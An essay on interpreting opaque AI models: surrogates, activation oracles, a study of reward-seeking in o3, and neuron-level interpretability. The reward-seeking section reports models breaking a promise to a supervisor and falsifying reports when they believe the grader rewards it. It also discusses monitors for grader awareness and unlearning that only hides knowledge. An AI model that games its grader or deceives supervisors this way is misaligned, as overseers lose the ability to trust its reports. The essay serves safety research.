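Doboszewski and Elder defend opaque models on different grounds. They draw on computational reliabilism, the view that people are justified in believing an algorithm's results if it gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if no one understands how the algorithm works. Astronomers can often make the independent checks that Doboszewski and Elder require, but a court cannot check a prediction that a defendant will reoffend until long after sentencing. Their defence is therefore a weak reply to Rudin in the cases that worry her most.

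Rudin's objection does not go far enough in one respect, because even a surrogate that always agreed with the network might reach its decisions in another way. The bank's network might refuse people based on postcode while the auditor's rules refuse them based on income. If everyone with a low income in the test data lives in the same few postcodes, the two will always agree, and the auditor will wrongly report that the network ignores where people live.

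### Language models that explain other models

The main advantage of studying an AI model is that researchers can see inside it. A surrogate trained only on outputs does not use this access, but some explainers do. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations.

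An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model it will explain. Researchers insert the original model's activations into the oracle's input, next to a question in English, and train the oracle to answer correctly. *Building Better Activation Oracles* describes the usual training material: conversations about activations, yes-or-no questions, and exercises in predicting the text that came before or after a given set of activations.

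Researchers can check an oracle's answers only on a target model whose hidden properties they already know. Karvonen and colleagues asked the oracle to name a secret word that one model had been trained to hint at but not say. They also asked it to identify the effect of fine-tuning that had made another model misaligned, meaning that the model no longer behaved as its developers intended. The oracle's training data had included no activations from fine-tuned models.

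An oracle's correct answer may still reveal little about the target model. Activations carry a lot of information about the text that produced them, so the oracle might reconstruct the text and answer from that, as a person could by reading it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives this as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate, and adds that vague and invented answers make them hard to use.

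Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, made the necessary comparison for two earlier kinds of explainer. They asked six types of factual question, such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. The explainers received activations from a model that had read the name of the country or athlete, while a copy of that model received only the text.

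| What answered the question | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer trained to answer questions about activations | 64% | 61% |
| Explainer without that training | 38% | 27% |
| Ordinary model reading only the text | 64% | 68% |

Access to the activations gave the explainers no overall advantage. Li and colleagues then trained another model to reconstruct the text from Llama's activations, and had an ordinary Llama answer from the reconstruction. The ordinary Llama averaged 64%, the same as the trained explainer, so the explainer's score could have come entirely from recovering the text.

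These questions were a poor test of whether an explainer can read a target's knowledge, because the explainer could already answer them itself. Li and colleagues therefore made up people with imaginary countries, foods and games, and trained a target model on their biographies. The target learned the facts, but both explainers scored zero on every type of question about them.

They next trained the explainers on the same imaginary world. The one that answered questions about activations then averaged 24%. But it averaged 27% when the activations came from an ordinary Llama, which had never been trained on these people and so had no knowledge of them. The explainer was using its own knowledge or guessing, and guesses would often be right because each question had at most ten possible answers.

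Another experiment used people whose tastes matched stereotypes about their names. Li and colleagues shuffled the tastes among the people and trained a target model on the shuffled data. When asked about this target's activations, the explainer gave the stereotyped answers more often than the answers the target had learned.

In these tests, the explainers did no better than a reader of the same text, and they sometimes attributed their own knowledge to the target. Li and colleagues used fairly small models, and Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on more varied data, so newer oracles may do better. Identifying the secret word is also a harder test, because the word never appears in the text. But someone who reads the hints may be able to guess it, so researchers should compare the oracle with a reader who has only the hints.

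Oracles can also fail to put into words a concept that the activations contain. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes such blind spots for particular concepts in fine-tuned oracles. An oracle's report of no deception is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers asked an oracle whether a model believed it was being evaluated or was in real use. They gave the oracle activations from three depths in the model and asked the question with the options in both orders, in case it favoured whichever came last. An oracle is itself an opaque predictor, so its answers are most useful as suggestions that researchers can test on the target model.

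### Different motives behind the same behaviour

AI companies often train language models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might learn to do what its users and developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what users and developers want, both kinds of model behave the same way, just as Kepler's and Newton's methods predict the same orbits. A surrogate model trained to predict their outputs in these cases could not show which kind produced them.

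Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Here, a model believes a statement only if it acts on it, and being able to repeat the statement is not enough.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, created these beliefs by fine-tuning models on invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and textbooks. In one set, OpenAI's grader might prefer double quotation marks in code, while users prefer single ones. The researchers fine-tuned a second copy of the model on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents described only what people and graders prefer, not how AI models behave, so they gave the models no AI behaviour to imitate. The researchers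 avoided putting the preferences in the prompt because a model might treat them as false or detect that it was being tested.

They then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated

gap = R(grader wants double, users want single) − R(grader wants single, users want double)

where R is the share of programs in which the model mostly used double quotation marks. A positive gap means that the model sided with the grader. For most comparisons, they replaced each share R with its log-odds, ln(R/(1 − R)), because a habit that is already almost universal cannot become much more common. On this scale, a rise from 98% to 99% counts as 0.70 and a rise from 50% to 60% as only 0.41.

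The two preferences must conflict. Early experiments gave misleading results because the documents described only one party's wishes. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style of code. It reasoned that the leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted the style. Its behaviour changed as much as if it had been trying to please European lawmakers.

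Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it failed for the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think the training had not fully overcome the original model's leaning towards the grader. That explanation is plausible, but the method still has not passed every test where the answer was known.

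They next studied four stages of a capability-only training run for OpenAI's o3, with no safety training. For each stage, they made 36 fine-tuned copies, covering three features of coding style, every pairing of four parties, and both directions of preference. The fourth party was European law, which they expected to matter little. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the models sided with the grader more and more as training went on, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. If later models had merely been better at absorbing documents, those gaps should have grown too.

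Choices about quotation marks are harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could only finish the task by using it. Some copies had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had learned the reverse.

| Stage of o3's training | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
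|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model did what it believed the grader rewarded in both conditions. It was honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though its documents said the leadership wanted the task finished. Someone who tested only that copy would have seen it keep its promise 91% of the time and might have concluded that it valued honesty. The pattern was similar in a second task, in which the model could falsify reports.

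This is good evidence that the late model's honesty depended on its beliefs about the grader, but it comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. Fine-tuning on the documents may also have changed the models in ways that nobody checked. The method cannot distinguish a model that pursues high scores for their own sake from one that pursues them to avoid being modified, because both act on their beliefs about the grader.

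Højmark and colleagues needed to be able to retrain o3, though they did not need to understand its weights. They could not have used a surrogate trained on o3's answers instead, because it might copy the answers without copying o3's motives, and its response to the documents would then reveal nothing about o3.

Researchers can also look for motives inside a model. Højmark and colleagues describe a monitor that Anthropic used on the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 during training. It detected signs of awareness of a grader in around 5% of sampled episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. When researchers weakened the internal representation of the grader in a later model, Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training scores fell, so the representation was affecting what it did.

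### Reading the neurons

The most direct way to study a network is to work out what each of its units, or neurons, does. Until recently, most researchers thought this would fail. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding because many of them respond to mixtures of apparently unrelated things. The standard example was a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

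The leading explanation for why one neuron responds to unrelated concepts was superposition, the idea that concepts share neurons because the network has too few for each to have its own. Researchers therefore trained a second model, called a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct the network's activity from a larger set of features, hoping that each feature would have one meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a surrogate for the network's activity rather than its outputs, but Rudin's objection still applies, because the autoencoder is unreliable wherever its reconstruction is wrong.

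Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that this detour is mostly unnecessary. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped publicise the cat-and-car neuron, now thinks that neuron detects V shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata thinks neurons that seem to have several functions usually started with one and developed the others from it. For instance, a language model's neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

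Cammarata divides the activity of each neuron in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, into a positive half and a negative half. By Cammarata's preliminary estimate, about 90% of these halves have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *I Can See Everything*, warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, because the earlier one was for a much older model, GPT-2 XL. When Cammarata re-examined that model with newer tools, about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons seemed to have one main meaning. The increase is still very large, but the percentage depends on what counts as one meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition is too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks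 Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

The percentage also depends on how much of a neuron's activity the researchers examine. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng found that a neuron's highest activations account for only a tiny part of its effect on the network, and that the inputs behind its weaker activations are often very different. Cammarata acknowledges that the choice matters. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and someone could count these responses as one job or several.

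Other groups have also found evidence that neurons are useful units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a language model's computation about as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do, and used neurons to trace the circuits behind the model's behaviour. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) wrote short descriptions of neurons and tested the descriptions partly by using them to predict when the neurons would fire.

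In an Anthropic study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute as well as what activates them. Each neuron in a language model adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's running state, multiplied by how active the neuron is. One neuron in Llama 3.1 makes the word "John" more likely in text about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its output is the same in both cases, though someone who looked only at the inputs might think it had two unrelated functions. An automatic description of what activates the neuron did not mention "John". Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled.

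The researchers also switched neurons off to learn how the model recalls facts. The model usually got a fact wrong only after they changed many neurons. Most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so a person can interpret parts of the process even though no single neuron holds the answer.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares neurons with trained tools on practical tasks. Neurons were better than a keyword search at detecting harmful text, but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples. A second model can therefore still be the better choice when the only goal is detection. Neurons were more helpful for finding things that a model's behaviour does not reveal. Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and judge the result by whether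 the model can still answer questions. Most of the methods that Shone and Dunlap tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it, and the neurons helped to show how. A surrogate trained on the model's answers would also have appeared to lack the knowledge.

Knowing what each neuron means doesn't explain how neurons work together. Nanda worries that a neuron with an innocent meaning could be part of a dangerous plan when it fires with others. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which make about 47 billion pairs, and a computation may involve far more than two neurons. Nobody could check every combination, so researchers need hypotheses about which ones matter.

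Knowing what a neuron represents may not tell researchers how the model uses it either. Suppose they found a neuron in o3 that represents the grader. It might be active because the model was aiming for a high score from the grader, or because the model was writing tests for a user and had to account for how those tests would be scored. To find out, the researchers could switch the neuron off while the model decides whether to keep its promise, and see whether its choice changes.
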